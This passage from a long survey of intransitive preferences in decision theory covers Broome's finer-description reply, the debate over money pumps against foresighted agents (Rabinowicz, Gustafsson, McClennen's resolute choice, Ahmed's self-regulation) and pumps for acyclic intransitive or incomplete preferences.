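| 65.6 | 16 | 61.8 |

The first two steps make things worse, the third makes no difference, and every later step makes things better. This ranking is transitive, and under it an ache can never be as bad as the year of torture. Its weakness is that once a pain has lasted nine years, no pain that is 10 per cent milder can be as bad, even if it lasts a billion years. Any limit of this kind leads to a similar result somewhere in the series.

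Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve pointed out in 2003 that a weaker form of the first claim does not produce a cycle. For every pain, there may be some milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough, but the reductions in intensity could shrink with each step. Intensities of 100, 75, 62.5 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 50, never get below 50. The argument therefore works only if the reductions add up to the whole distance from torture to ache, and the claim about each step is less obvious when the steps have a fixed size.

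Each step may also seem to make things worse because people are judging by a rule that sometimes misleads. Someone who decides by duration when the difference in intensity is small, but by intensity when it is large, is using the rule that Tversky expected of people choosing between his gambles. People who reason this way about gambles often want to correct the result. This is a reason for caution about the first claim but doesn't refute it, since the rule may still give the right answer for two neighbouring pains.

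The philosopher John Broome replies more directly that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". "Better" is the comparative of "good", as "taller" is of "tall". If one person is taller than a second and the second is taller than a third, we know without measuring that the first is taller than the third. Broome holds that every comparative works this way, so anyone who says that betterness is cyclic either has misjudged one of the comparisons or is talking about some other relation.

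If Broome is right, the four claims do not refute transitivity and one of the others must be false, though his reply does not show which. Temkin can also answer that even if the relation he has in mind isn't strictly "better than", people still need to know which of two outcomes to choose. The point about meaning does not carry over directly to preferences, because "prefers" describes an attitude. Some comparisons, such as "A usually beats B", also do form cycles. But if Broome is right, someone with cyclic preferences cannot defend all of them by saying that she always prefers the better option.

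### Describing outcomes more finely

Broome's other reply, in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), concerns cases like regret. He imagines a man called Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between staying at home and going mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

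Broome points out that staying at home is cowardly only if Maurice has turned down the mountains. Staying home after turning down Rome is therefore a different outcome from staying home after turning down the mountains. Maurice's preferences then form a transitive ranking of four outcomes, from best to worst: staying home after turning down Rome, going to Rome, mountaineering, and staying home after turning down the mountains.

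The danger is that anyone can escape a cycle in this way, as they can with Davidson and colleagues' device of treating one option at two times as two options. If A/b means "A when B was refused", three options offered in pairs become six: A/b and B/a in the first choice, B/c and C/b in the second, and C/a and A/c in the third. No outcome appears in more than one choice, so no set of answers can form a cycle. Mr. S. could say that the full professorship is a different job when he has refused the associate post than when he has refused the assistant post.

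Broome answers that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If A/b and A/c do not differ in this way, rationality requires indifference between them. They then count as the same option, and the preferences are cyclic again.

The finer description also has a drawback. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and the comparison affects only how she values A. Her ranking, from best to worst, must then be A/b (A with B refused), B, C, A/c (A with C refused). This commits her to preferring A/b to A/c. She can never act on that preference, because nobody can offer her a choice between the two, but it is still fair to ask her for a reason for it.

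The person with the cubed differences has a reason to distinguish A with C refused from A with B refused, because the first gives her a chance of a large pleasant surprise and the second a chance of a large regret. The gambler has a reason too, since a bet on A is worth more when the opponent is B. In both cases the finer description fits what the person cares about, and under that description their preferences are transitive. It is harder to see what reason the self-torturer could give, since setting 500 feels the same and pays the same whether he turned down 499 or 501. A given pain in the spectrum is also the same whichever alternative was refused, so Broome's distinction doesn't remove these cycles.

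The redescription therefore preserves transitivity as a meaningful constraint, but only with the help of judgements about what it is rational to care about. Broome accepts this and uses it against the view, associated with David Hume, that reason places no constraints on a person's basic preferences. Someone who holds that view cannot rule out any distinction between options, and so cannot use transitivity to test anyone's choices. Anand, by contrast, argues that a suitable description can make cyclic choices look transitive and transitive choices look cyclic. If so, the formal axiom alone cannot show that anyone is irrational, and a critic of Mr. S. has to argue that the two descriptions of the full professorship do not differ in any way that matters.

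Choice frequencies don't settle which description is correct. In *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) compare two groups of people. The first group's value for each option depends on the other options in the menu, and they choose options in proportion to those values. The second group has a fixed value for each option, but also a penalty for each way of dividing their choices among the options. Under a condition which implies that improving an option never lowers its chance of being chosen, the two groups choose with the same frequencies. Fosgerau and Rehbeck analyse one menu at a time, so the penalties may differ between menus, and the rejected options can still affect choices through them. They conclude that telling the two groups apart takes further evidence, such as decision times or brain imaging. Such evidence could show whether Maurice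 thinks about the mountains when he decides to stay at home, but not whether it is rational for him to mind being a coward.

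## Whether an agent that looks ahead can be pumped, from 1986

The department head can take money from Mr. S. because Mr. S. treats each offer as if it were the last. In *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that nobody has to choose this way. Once Mr. S. sees where the trades are leading, he can turn one down and keep his money, without giving up his cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz observed in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that this reply had helped to make the money-pump argument quite unpopular.

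A trader who knows more than his customers can profit even from reasonable people, so losing money to him is not evidence of irrationality. Defenders of the money-pump argument therefore accept that the agent must know the whole series of offers from the start.

### Working back from the last offer

The standard way to look ahead is backward induction. The agent works out what he would choose at the last offer, takes that as settled when he considers the offer before it, and continues back to the first.

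Suppose Mr. S. starts with the full professorship (A), and the department head offers him the assistant professorship (C) in exchange. If he accepts, he can then swap C for the associate professorship (B), and then swap B for A if he also pays $20. He would end up with the full professorship minus $20 (A−). Any refusal ends the trading. Mr. S. prefers A− to B, B to C, and C to both A and A−.

| Offer, starting from the last | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
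|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A for B, at $20 | A− | B | Accept |
| Second: B for C | A− | C | Refuse |
| First: C for A | C | A | Accept |

At the second offer he would like B, but he knows he would then pay to exchange it for A. He prefers C to A−, so he keeps C. Knowing this, he accepts the first offer and stops there. He ends up with a job he prefers to the one he started with and has paid nothing.

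### A trader who repeats his offers

Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a pump that works even on an agent with foresight. In this version, the department head makes three offers whatever Mr. S. does, and each offer depends only on the job Mr. S. holds at the time. The head offers C in exchange for A, B in exchange for C, and A in exchange for B plus $20. If Mr. S. refuses an offer, he gets the same one in the next round.

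In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) uses the example of an ice-cream seller. Jones has a pint of vanilla. Refusing the first swap does not guarantee that she will keep it, because she may accept the same swap later.

At the third and last offer, Mr. S. accepts whatever he is holding, since he prefers the job on offer. His choice at the second offer then looks like this:

| Job held at the second offer | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
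|---|---|---|---|
| C, having accepted the first offer | B, then A− | C, then B | Accept |
| A, having refused the first offer | C, then B | A, then C | Accept |

So accepting the first offer leads to A− and refusing it leads to B. Because he prefers A−, he makes all three trades and pays $20 for the job he had at the start.

This argument assumes that Mr. S would choose rationally, and would expect himself to keep choosing rationally, even after an irrational choice. Suppose he believes that if he accepted the first offer, he would stubbornly hold on to C and refuse B twice. Accepting would then lead to C and refusing would lead to B, so he should refuse. His belief is consistent, because he would be stubborn only after a first step that was already irrational. Backward induction rules out such beliefs only by assuming that a person who has just made a mistake will make no more.

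### Paying to hear no more offers

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this difficulty by putting the fee first. Mr. S. again holds A, and the department head has three offers. Mr. S. can first pay $20 to keep A. If he declines, he can swap A for B, and if he declines that, he can swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the trading, and if he refuses all three, he keeps A for free.

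| Offer, starting from the last | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C | Accept |
| First: keep A for $20 | A− | B | Accept |

Mr. S. pays $20 at once to avoid ending up with B. He knows he would take C at the last offer, so he would take B at the second to avoid ending up with C.

The advantage of this design is that the choice backward induction recommends always ends the trading. The argument therefore needs to assume only that Mr. S. stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, at points he can reach without an irrational choice. The proof has two steps:

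1. Suppose that it would be rational to refuse both of the first two offers. Then Mr. S. is still rational at the third offer and takes C. At the second offer he expects this, and he prefers B to C, so refusing B is irrational after all.
2. Suppose that it would be rational to refuse at least the first offer. Then he is still rational at the second, where he takes B, as the first step showed. At the first offer he expects this, and he prefers A− to B, so refusing to pay is irrational after all.

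Either way the supposition leads to a contradiction, so refusing the first offer is irrational. The same proof fails for the pump with repeated offers, because accepting the first offer leads to further choices. If accepting might be irrational, nothing guarantees what Mr. S. would do afterwards.

The pump also works on longer cycles. The trader first asks the agent to pay to keep what he has. If the agent refuses, the trader offers him the other options one by one, in the order of the cycle.

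The fee can also be much larger. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series of about a hundred million offers. Working backward from the last, the offers are C for one cent, B for two cents, A for three cents, and so on to the first, which is A for $1,000,000.02. The agent accepts the first offer. The scheme works if a difference of one cent never reverses any preference in the cycle, however much the agent is paying. Mr. S. probably would not meet this condition. If he were deep in debt, he would have good reason to prefer the higher salary every time, and his preferences would no longer form a cycle.

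The complaint that money pumps cost people only trivial sums goes back at least to Burros in 1974, and Schick answered it by pointing out that any payment for something one could have kept for free is enough.

In a related set-up that Rabinowicz published in 2001, the agent misses a gain instead of suffering a loss. Mr. S. holds A, and can swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A with a small bonus. A refusal ends the trading. He would rather have C than A with the bonus, so he would refuse the last swap. He would therefore refuse the second, to keep B, and the first, to keep A. He misses a bonus he could have had by making all three swaps, but nobody profits from him. Rabinowicz thought then that a trader could not take money from a foresighted agent unless some of the recommended choices led to further offers, but the pump of 2020 showed that he was wrong.

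The department head gains nothing from offering B or C for free, so Mr. S. needs some reason to believe that those offers would follow. Gustafsson again replies that the situation need only be possible.

Dougherty's "deluxe" pump is meant to work without backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. He can swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A plus a small fee. He prefers to make each swap whatever he does about the others, and after all three he again has one unit of each, minus the fee. Dougherty admits that this works only for goods that come in units, and only if the agent's preference for another unit does not depend on how many he has. Ice cream might meet these conditions, but professorships do not. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that accepting one swap must not affect later choices, which is hard to guarantee.

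In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (2024), Gustafsson restates the pump of 2020 and remarks that the point has not quite caught on, citing works by Sergio Tenenbaum and Johann Frick from 2020 and 2022. He is right on the narrow point that foresight alone does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences from every pump, though it does stop the pump of 1955.

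### Plans that the agent later drops

Mr. S. could have kept A without paying anything by refusing all three offers. Some philosophers object that this plan was not available to him, because at the first offer he could not make his later self refuse C. If so, paying $20 was the best he could do. Katie Steele replied in 2010 that the argument is a criticism of his preferences, and that those preferences are why he could not count on himself to refuse.

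Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. An agent first judges a plan best, or at least acceptable, and later prefers to abandon it although he has learned nothing new. Someone with a transitive ranking of the jobs doesn't have this problem. If he ranks A first when all the jobs are available, he still ranks it first when only A and C are left.

An agent can be pumped if he chooses a plan without asking whether he will carry it out. Suppose Mr. S. picks an acceptable result from all those he could reach and sets out towards it. In the first pump he might aim for B, which means accepting two swaps and refusing the third. But once he holds B, he prefers A−, so he accepts the third swap too and pays for it.

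Edward McClennen's answer, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), was resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even at points where he would have chosen differently without it. A resolute Mr. S. refuses all three offers and keeps A and his $20. Quinn similarly advises the self-torturer to pick a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

Resolute choice requires a plan worth adopting, and some cycles leave the agent without one. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can make a rational choice when all the options are available at once, and vicious if he cannot. The person who scores each gamble against everything she would reject has a benign cycle, because she finds all three gambles equally acceptable. If Mr. S. regards every job as ruled out by some other job, his cycle is vicious, and he has no reason to adopt any particular plan. Rabinowicz's pump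 with repeated offers works on foresighted agents with either kind of cycle, but those with benign cycles can escape it by being resolute.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of what a resolute agent does, and argues that none of them rescues cyclic preferences.

On the simplest account, Mr. S. refuses C at the last offer although he still prefers it to A. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an all-things-considered preference already includes whatever the plan is worth to him. Refusing C was useful as part of a plan that saved $20, but by the last offer the $20 is safe whichever job he takes, so the plan no longer gives him a reason to refuse.

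A defender can reply that Mr. S. keeps his $20 only because he is disposed to refuse C. If he were disposed to take C once the danger had passed, he would have foreseen that at the start and paid. Gustafsson grants that this reasoning may be compelling when Mr. S. adopts the plan, but denies that it has any force at the last offer, where the alternative to following the plan is C rather than A−.

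Mr. S. could also change his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that he stops wanting C. Several critics of the money pump have pointed out that people may revise their preferences. But if Mr. S. has to give up his cycle to keep his money, the argument against the cycle has succeeded. It is also unclear whether he can make this change. Gustafsson treats it as an option added at the start of the original series of offers. Even with that option, changing his preferences might have drawbacks, and if they were bad enough, Mr. S. would rather pay the $20.

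He makes the same reply to the suggestion that an agent who adopts a plan cannot depart from it. Such a plan would be like locking a door, and locking the door is one more option. In ordinary life, people can break the plans they make.

Two further accounts appeal to a wish to be steadfast. In the first, this wish is a second-order preference that overrides Mr. S.'s ordinary preferences. Gustafsson answers that anything Mr. S. cares about is already part of his overall preferences. In the second, the wish is part of his overall preferences, and he prefers "A, as planned" to "C, against the plan", although he would take C over A if he had made no plan. Gustafsson holds that this preference is irrational, because having once decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. The reasons are the considerations behind the decision, if they still apply.

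On the remaining account, the agent should follow his plan unless he prefers not to. This does not help Mr. S., who prefers C at the last offer, but it matters for agents who have no preference between following a plan and leaving it.

Changing one's preferences does concede the point, and a plan that removes options does alter the problem. The case against simply carrying out the plan is weaker, because it assumes that a rational choice must suit the agent's preferences among the options he still has. McClennen denied that assumption, and he could point out that his agent ends up with the same job and $20 more. Gustafsson can reply that a useful disposition may still produce irrational acts.

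Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute agent avoids the pump, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to actions one at a time. The money-pump argument must establish the stronger claim that keeping to the plan is irrational. If rationality merely permits Mr. S. to keep to his plan, he can keep his money and his cyclic preferences without doing anything irrational.

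### Whether past choices matter

This dispute rests on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on options he has already passed up.

One objection is that this describes an agent with no memory. Someone who remembers could consider every possible outcome at the start, choose one in which he has not paid for his own job, and refuse any offer that would take him away from it.

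The principle is only that refused options have no weight of their own. It allows the agent to remember them, and Mr. S. knows which jobs he has refused. It also allows the past to matter by changing what the remaining options are like, as when a diner refuses a third dessert because he has eaten two. The objection is better put as a claim that refused options should sometimes have weight, and the agent's memory of them alone does not establish that.

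Schick suggested that Mr. S. may prefer A− to B in general, yet prefer B to the outcome "A− when he could have kept A". He then refuses to pay in the pump of 2020, although his preferences among the jobs are still cyclic. Gustafsson applies a rule close to Broome's and counts the two versions of A− as the same outcome, because he thinks it irrational to care about the difference. In the pump of 1955, Mr. S. has lost the chance to keep A for free once he holds B, and he should treat that loss like any other sunk cost.

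In the 2020 pump, by contrast, the fee comes first, before Mr. S. has lost anything. Gustafsson replies that Mr. S. can already predict that he will not end up with A for free, because he will take B if he refuses to pay. Gustafsson concludes that Mr. S. should regard the chance of getting A for free as lost, even though he has not yet lost it.

This reply is in tension with the charge against Mr. S. The charge is that he pays for A when he could have kept it for free, but under the defence of separability he should treat keeping A for free as out of reach. These can both be true, since he is physically able to refuse every offer and can also predict that he won't. But a critic may fairly ask why his ability to refuse should count when we judge his preferences, while only the prediction counts when he chooses. Steele answers that Mr. S's preferences alone are to blame for the prediction,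 which is convincing only if he should not have been resolute.

By contrast, the woman whose preferences cycle because of regret can consider a gamble she has rejected without violating separability, because having rejected it affects how she will feel later. Once her outcomes include that regret, her preferences no longer form a cycle that a money pump could exploit.

### Avoiding results one would not have chosen

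Arif Ahmed proposed another defence, self-regulation, in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2017). Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden had suggested a similar idea in 2001. A self-regulating agent first asks which outcomes he might choose if he could pick directly from all those within reach. He then avoids, where possible, any step that could rationally lead to any other outcome.

To say which results are in the group, he needs a rule that works for cycles. One such rule excludes an option if another option beats both it and everything it beats. Mr. S. prefers A to A−, and A also beats B, the only job that A− beats, so the rule excludes A−. It doesn't exclude A, B or C. A self-regulating Mr. S. therefore refuses to pay $20 at the start, since that would give him A−.

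*Money-Pump Arguments* says the two-step proof still applies to a self-regulating agent. He prefers A− to B and knows that refusing leads to B, so refusing is irrational. Ahmed replied that even if self-regulating agents are irrational, nobody takes their money, which is true but does not defend their preferences. Ahmed also replied that an agent should choose as self-regulation recommends even when he holds his later choices fixed, but Gustafsson says this assumes what Ahmed needs to prove. Much the same objection could be made to Gustafsson's proof, which assumes that Mr. S. should compare only the two results he expects.

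Some pumps leave the self-regulating agent fewer ways out. In one by John Cantwell, Mr. S. first chooses among three pairs and then takes one job from the pair, with a minus sign again marking a fee:

| Pair | His choice | What he could have had free from another pair |
|---|---|---|
| A− or B | A− | A |
| B− or C | B− | B |
| C− or A | C− | C |

Whichever pair he chooses, he pays for a job that another pair offered free. Ahmed objected that this is not exploitation, because Mr. S. may start with A and finish with C−, which he prefers to A, and the trader has to supply the assistant professorship.

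Gustafsson's own pump for such agents uses a lottery. Mr. S. holds a ticket that gives him an equal chance of each job. After the draw, the department head will offer to replace the job he has won with the one he prefers to it, for $40, so he would exchange A for C, B for A, or C for B. Mr. S. can pay $20 before the draw to avoid this offer.

He expects to accept the swap after any draw, so if he doesn't pay now, he faces an equal chance of each job and a certain loss of $40. Paying now gives him the same chances for $20. He could have had those chances for free by refusing both offers. Self-regulation doesn't help him decide whether to pay, because he expects either choice to lead to a result he would not have picked from the full range.

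This pump relies on the principle that the same chances at a lower price are better. Someone with cyclic preferences can reject that principle, plausible as it sounds. Suppose the draw gives Mr. S. the full professorship. He would rather swap it for C at $40 than have paid $20 and kept it, and the same is true of the other two draws. So if he compares the two courses draw by draw, he prefers to wait. Regret theory also lets an agent prefer a gamble that offers worse chances overall, so its defenders have already rejected the principle.

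### What a sure loss proves

Rabinowicz separated two claims that earlier writers had treated as one: that a trader can exploit people with cyclic preferences, and that this shows their preferences to be irrational. After 1997 he accepted the first but still doubted the second. He argued that if cyclic preferences are irrational, something other than the money pump must show it. The 2020 paper leaves the question open.

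He compared the pump with a Dutch book against people who violate a condition called Reflection, which requires a person's present degrees of belief to agree with those he expects to have later. Violating Reflection can be reasonable. Someone who expects that a few drinks will make him overconfident about driving home, for example, shouldn't adopt that confidence now. A persistent bookmaker can still arrange bets that guarantee such a person a loss, so a guaranteed loss does not always reveal a mistake.

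The comparison is limited because the drinker's beliefs change and he can blame the loss on his later self, whereas Mr. S. has the same preferences throughout and never loses his judgement. In 2015 Brian Hedden instead drew a comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both finish worse off than if they had cooperated. If that doesn't show either of them to be irrational, perhaps a person at different times can also lose without being irrational. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma depends on the two people wanting different things, whereas Mr. S. wants the same things at every offer and knows what he has done so far. One would expect him to be able to cooperate with himself.

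Another dispute is about which principle makes the loss irrational. In 2002 Isaac Levi described money-pump arguments as designed to show that people with cyclic preferences choose options dominated by others available to them. One possible principle is that a rational person never ends up with something when he prefers another available option. Someone with cyclic preferences violates this principle whichever job he takes, so the argument doesn't need the trades. Anyone who defends cyclic preferences will also reject the principle, so an argument that relies on it assumes its conclusion.

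The argument is stronger with the narrower principle Gustafsson adopts in his book, that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could keep for free. Mr. S. can defend choosing C over A by pointing to the salary, but he has no defense for choosing A− over A.

In 2013 Gustafsson had argued nearly the opposite, that the trades only illustrated the problem and could be left out. He relied instead on the objection that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three jobs, a problem that foresight and planning do not remove. Levy made the point about pairs and larger choices in reply to this argument. Gustafsson had said it was enough to stipulate that Mr. S. must choose something, but stipulating what he does cannot settle what he prefers. Maurice, for example, can choose Rome from all three holidays and be content, since going to Rome seems cultured rather than cowardly.

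Levy concluded that the single-choice version is no better than the version with trades. The 2020 pump answers part of his objection. At each offer Mr. S. compares just two results, the one he gets by accepting and the one he expects if he refuses, so his preferences between pairs seem to be all he needs. The series of offers is therefore needed, because it breaks a choice among several options into choices between two. But Levy's objection applies again if Mr. S. may consider the whole range of results at every stage, which separability forbids.

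A more general worry is that the argument proves too much, because a trader could also exploit people with transitive preferences. Suppose he makes someone an endless series of offers, each adding a little to the money she has received. She can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth accepting, but accepting them all leaves her worse off than when she started.

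Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, she would foresee at the first offer that she was going to end up paying, and would refuse. She can avoid the loss by stopping at some point, but wherever she stops, accepting one more offer would have given her more, so she always ends up with less than she could have had. Gustafsson therefore doesn't treat every inferior result as a sign of irrationality, and insists on cases where the agent pays someone for what she could have kept by walking away.

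In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), Rabinowicz gave a more modest account of what such arguments achieve. He argued that competent agents can be exploited only if they decide issues one at a time instead of all together. Making every decision as part of a single plan would protect them, but this is often demanding and inconvenient, especially when the opportunities are spread over years. On this account, people who want the convenience of taking decisions as they come have a reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but someone who could settle everything in advance and keep to it would not need that protection.

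## Money pumps without a strict cycle, from 2010

The money pumps described so far work only on someone whose preferences form a cycle, so a small change to Mr. S.'s preferences stops them. Suppose he values the two steps in rank between the assistant professorship (C) and the full professorship (A) at exactly $1,000. He still prefers A to the associate professorship (B), and B to C, but he is indifferent between A and C, so his preferences are intransitive without forming a cycle.

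Starting from C, Mr. S. pays $25 for B and another $25 for A, as in the 1955 example. The department head cannot charge him to swap A for C, because he has no reason to pay for that trade. If the head offers C for free, Mr. S. might take it and be back where he started with $50 less, but he might equally keep A.

The pump of 2020 fails for the same reason. Its last offer is C in exchange for A. Since Mr. S. may refuse that offer, he may also turn down B at the second offer in the hope of keeping A. He then need not pay $20 at the start.

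The café customer who cares only about taste is even harder to pump. Her only strict preference is for three lumps of sugar over one, so only one trade in the circle is worth any money to her.

### Breaking ties with small fees

One repair is to turn each tie into a strict preference by adding a small fee or bonus. The online essay *Money pumping* takes this step for granted, reasoning that a trader can add a tiny trinket to any trade that leaves the agent indifferent. McClennen set out a version with fees in 1990.

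Suppose the café customer would pay more than 20 cents to have three lumps instead of one, and the café charges nothing extra for one lump, 10 cents for two and 20 cents for three. She likes one lump and two lumps equally, so she prefers one because it is cheaper. She prefers two lumps to three for the same reason. But she prefers three lumps at 20 cents to one lump for free. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the earlier money pumps work on her.

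The repair assumes that if she is indifferent between x and y, and prefers y to y with a fee, then she prefers x to y with a fee. This is a case of transitivity, so an argument for transitivity that relies on it assumes part of its conclusion. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who is offered free trips to Austin and Boston. They might be indifferent between the two trips, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar.

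Gustafsson answers that an attitude that stays the same when one option is made a dollar better or worse behaves like a preferential gap, and that a money pump designed for gaps also works on it. His defence of the repair therefore depends on his argument against gaps.

For the altered Mr. S., Gustafsson has another pump with a weaker assumption. It requires only that a bonus added to one of two equally good options does not make that option worse than the other. Let C+ be the assistant professorship with an extra $10 in salary, a bonus small enough that Mr. S. still prefers B to C+. He holds A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

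| Offer, starting from the last | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: C for A | C | A | Either |
| Third: C+ for A | C+ | C or A | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C+ | Accept |
| First: keep A for $20 | A with $20 less | B | Accept |

At the third offer he has nothing to gain by refusing, because C+ is at least as good as both C and A. If he refuses, he might end up with C, which is worse than C+. So he accepts, and reasoning backward from that choice leads him to pay $20 for the job he already had.

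This pump also assumes that Mr. S. can compare C+ with A, and that he is cautious even if he knows how he would break the tie at the fourth offer. It does not work on the café customer, because the option with the bonus would have to be two lumps. With the bonus, she would prefer two lumps to one, so she would not take one lump at the second offer.

### Gambles that turn a tie into a cycle

In 2010 Gustafsson proposed a different way to get a strict cycle, which he published as *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences*. Instead of changing the options, he combined them into gambles. A roulette wheel with three colours can decide how many lumps the café customer gets:

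| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | One | Two | Three |
| G2 | Two | Three | One |
| G3 | Three | One | Two |

G1 and G2 are equally good for her on red and blue, but on green G1 gives her three lumps and G2 gives her one. G2 is better than G3 on blue and equally good otherwise. G3 is better than G1 on red and equally good otherwise.

Gustafsson then applies a dominance principle. A rational person prefers one gamble to another if the first is at least as good in every event and better in some event with positive probability. So she prefers G1 to G2, G2 to G3, and G3 to G1. A trader can pump her with the gambles, although he could not with the coffees.

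Applying the dominance principle doesn't involve comparing one lump with three by way of two, so the principle doesn't assume transitivity as the fee did, but someone could still reject it. If the three colours are equally likely, each gamble gives the customer the same one-in-three chance of each cup. If she cares only about her chances, as in Fishburn's theory, the three gambles are the same to her, and dominance would require her to prefer a gamble to itself. Anyone who accepts dominance and cares only about chances must therefore have transitive preferences among the cups before any trading starts, so the argument depends mainly on the dominance principle.

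Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepted the principle but found two difficulties in applying it. The first is that the probabilities are the agent's own. If the customer distrusts the wheel and believes that red never comes up, G3 loses its only advantage over G1, and the cycle disappears. Mongin describes her remaining preferences as a well-behaved ordering, but they are still intransitive, because she is now indifferent between G1 and G3 while preferring G1 to G2 and G2 to G3.

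The second difficulty is that a person's preferences may depend on the event. Mongin imagines a rock climber choosing between three peaks: Mont Blanc (4,810 m), Monte Rosa (4,633 m) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 m). The climber does not know how fit he will be in a year. He will find all three climbs equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he is in mediocre shape. He will care which one he does only if he is in fair shape. Even then, he can tell peaks apart only when their heights differ enough, so he prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but is indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of them.

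Suppose Gustafsson's gambles depend on the climber's fitness instead of a colour. The climber has a strict preference in only one event, so only one of the three comparisons between gambles is strict, and there is no cycle. Mongin shows that a cycle needs at least three strict preferences across the events.

Using a roulette wheel instead does not satisfy Mongin, because the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness whatever colour came up. But Gustafsson's later version of the dominance principle allows the result in each event to be uncertain. If the colour gives no information about the climber's fitness, his overall preference between two climbs should be the same on red as on blue, and the cycle returns. Mongin concluded that the argument is valid but restricted in scope.

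### A bonus that settles one choice but not the other

The customer at the travel agency has a similar pattern of preferences. She always takes Paris with a dollar off (P+) over plain Paris (P), but she hesitates between Rome (R) and either Paris trip. If her hesitation is indifference, her preferences are intransitive. If it is a preferential gap, they are incomplete but can be transitive.

As *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* points out, no single utility function fits her, since giving P and R the same utility would put P+ above R. The usual alternative is to describe her with a set of complete rankings. One might give more weight to museums and rank P+ over P over R, while another might give more weight to ruins and rank R over P+ over P. She prefers one tour to another only if all her rankings place it higher.

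van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which a case like hers reveals incompleteness. They also conclude that such a case need not make rational choice impossible. If the agency offers her all three tours, for example, she can take either P+ or Rome without preferring another tour to the one she takes.

A series of offers can still cost her the dollar. She holds P+, and the agency offers to swap it for Rome. She doesn't prefer P+ to Rome, so she may accept. The agency then offers to swap Rome for P, and again she may accept. She ends up with P when she could have kept P+, which she prefers. Gustafsson credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997.

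Her preferences allow both swaps but don't require either. She may keep P+. She may also stop at Rome, in which case the agency has only sold her a different holiday.

A variant by Peter Hammond removes the safe first move. Let R+ be Rome with a dollar off. The customer first chooses between two brochures, one offering P+ or R and the other offering P or R+. Whichever brochure she chooses, she may then pick the full-price tour, which the other brochure offered for a dollar less. But she can still avoid the loss by picking the discounted tour.

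### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

To get a pump that forces the agent to pay, Gustafsson first argues that the customer should never swap P+ for Rome in Chang's case, even if she would then stop at Rome. The argument has four steps:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because she ends up with P when she could have kept P+. If her beliefs and preferences are not at fault, at least one of the two choices must be irrational.
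2. The second choice is not irrational. By then P+ is out of reach, and she does not prefer Rome to P.
3. So if she makes both swaps, the first one is irrational.
4. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she actually does later. So the first swap is irrational even if she goes on to keep Rome.

This makes her cautious. She avoids any path that could end in something worse than what she can have now, unless it could also end in something better. Her caution protects her from Chang's pump, but the agency can exploit it. Suppose she holds the plain Paris tour, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

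| Offer, starting from the last | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: Rome at $1 extra | Rome, $1 poorer | Paris | Either |
| Third: Rome | Rome | Rome, $1 poorer, or Paris | Accept |
| Second: keep Paris for $2 | Paris, $2 poorer | Rome | Either |
| First: keep Paris for $1 | Paris, $1 poorer | Paris, $2 poorer, or Rome | Accept |

She takes Rome at the third offer to avoid the risk of paying an extra dollar for it, and she pays a dollar at the first offer to avoid the risk of paying two. She could have kept Paris for free by refusing every offer.

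The pump works only if her gap survives small changes on both sides, so that neither a dollar extra for Rome nor two dollars extra for Paris settles the choice. Gustafsson assumes that a person too perplexed to be moved by a small cost on one side will be equally perplexed by a small cost on the other. That fits the customer well, since she still hesitates when either city is discounted.

Gustafsson argues that completeness doesn't require people to have an opinion about everything, only a disposition to rank any two options when the question comes up, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. His arguments for full transitivity and for the remaining axioms of expected utility theory all assume completeness, but his argument against strict cycles does not.

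Rabinowicz objects to the first step. The customer's museum ranking supports swapping Rome for P, and her ruins ranking supports swapping P+ for Rome, but neither ranking supports doing both. So perhaps the pair of swaps is irrational even though neither swap is irrational on its own. Gustafsson answers that the customer makes the choices one at a time, so a requirement that rules out the pair but neither individual choice would never guide her.

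The fourth step is harder to accept. If the customer knows she would keep Rome, the first swap carries no risk, and it is strange to call the swap irrational because of something she will not do. The pump in the table has the same weakness, because she pays a dollar to protect herself from a decision that only she can make and that her preferences never require.

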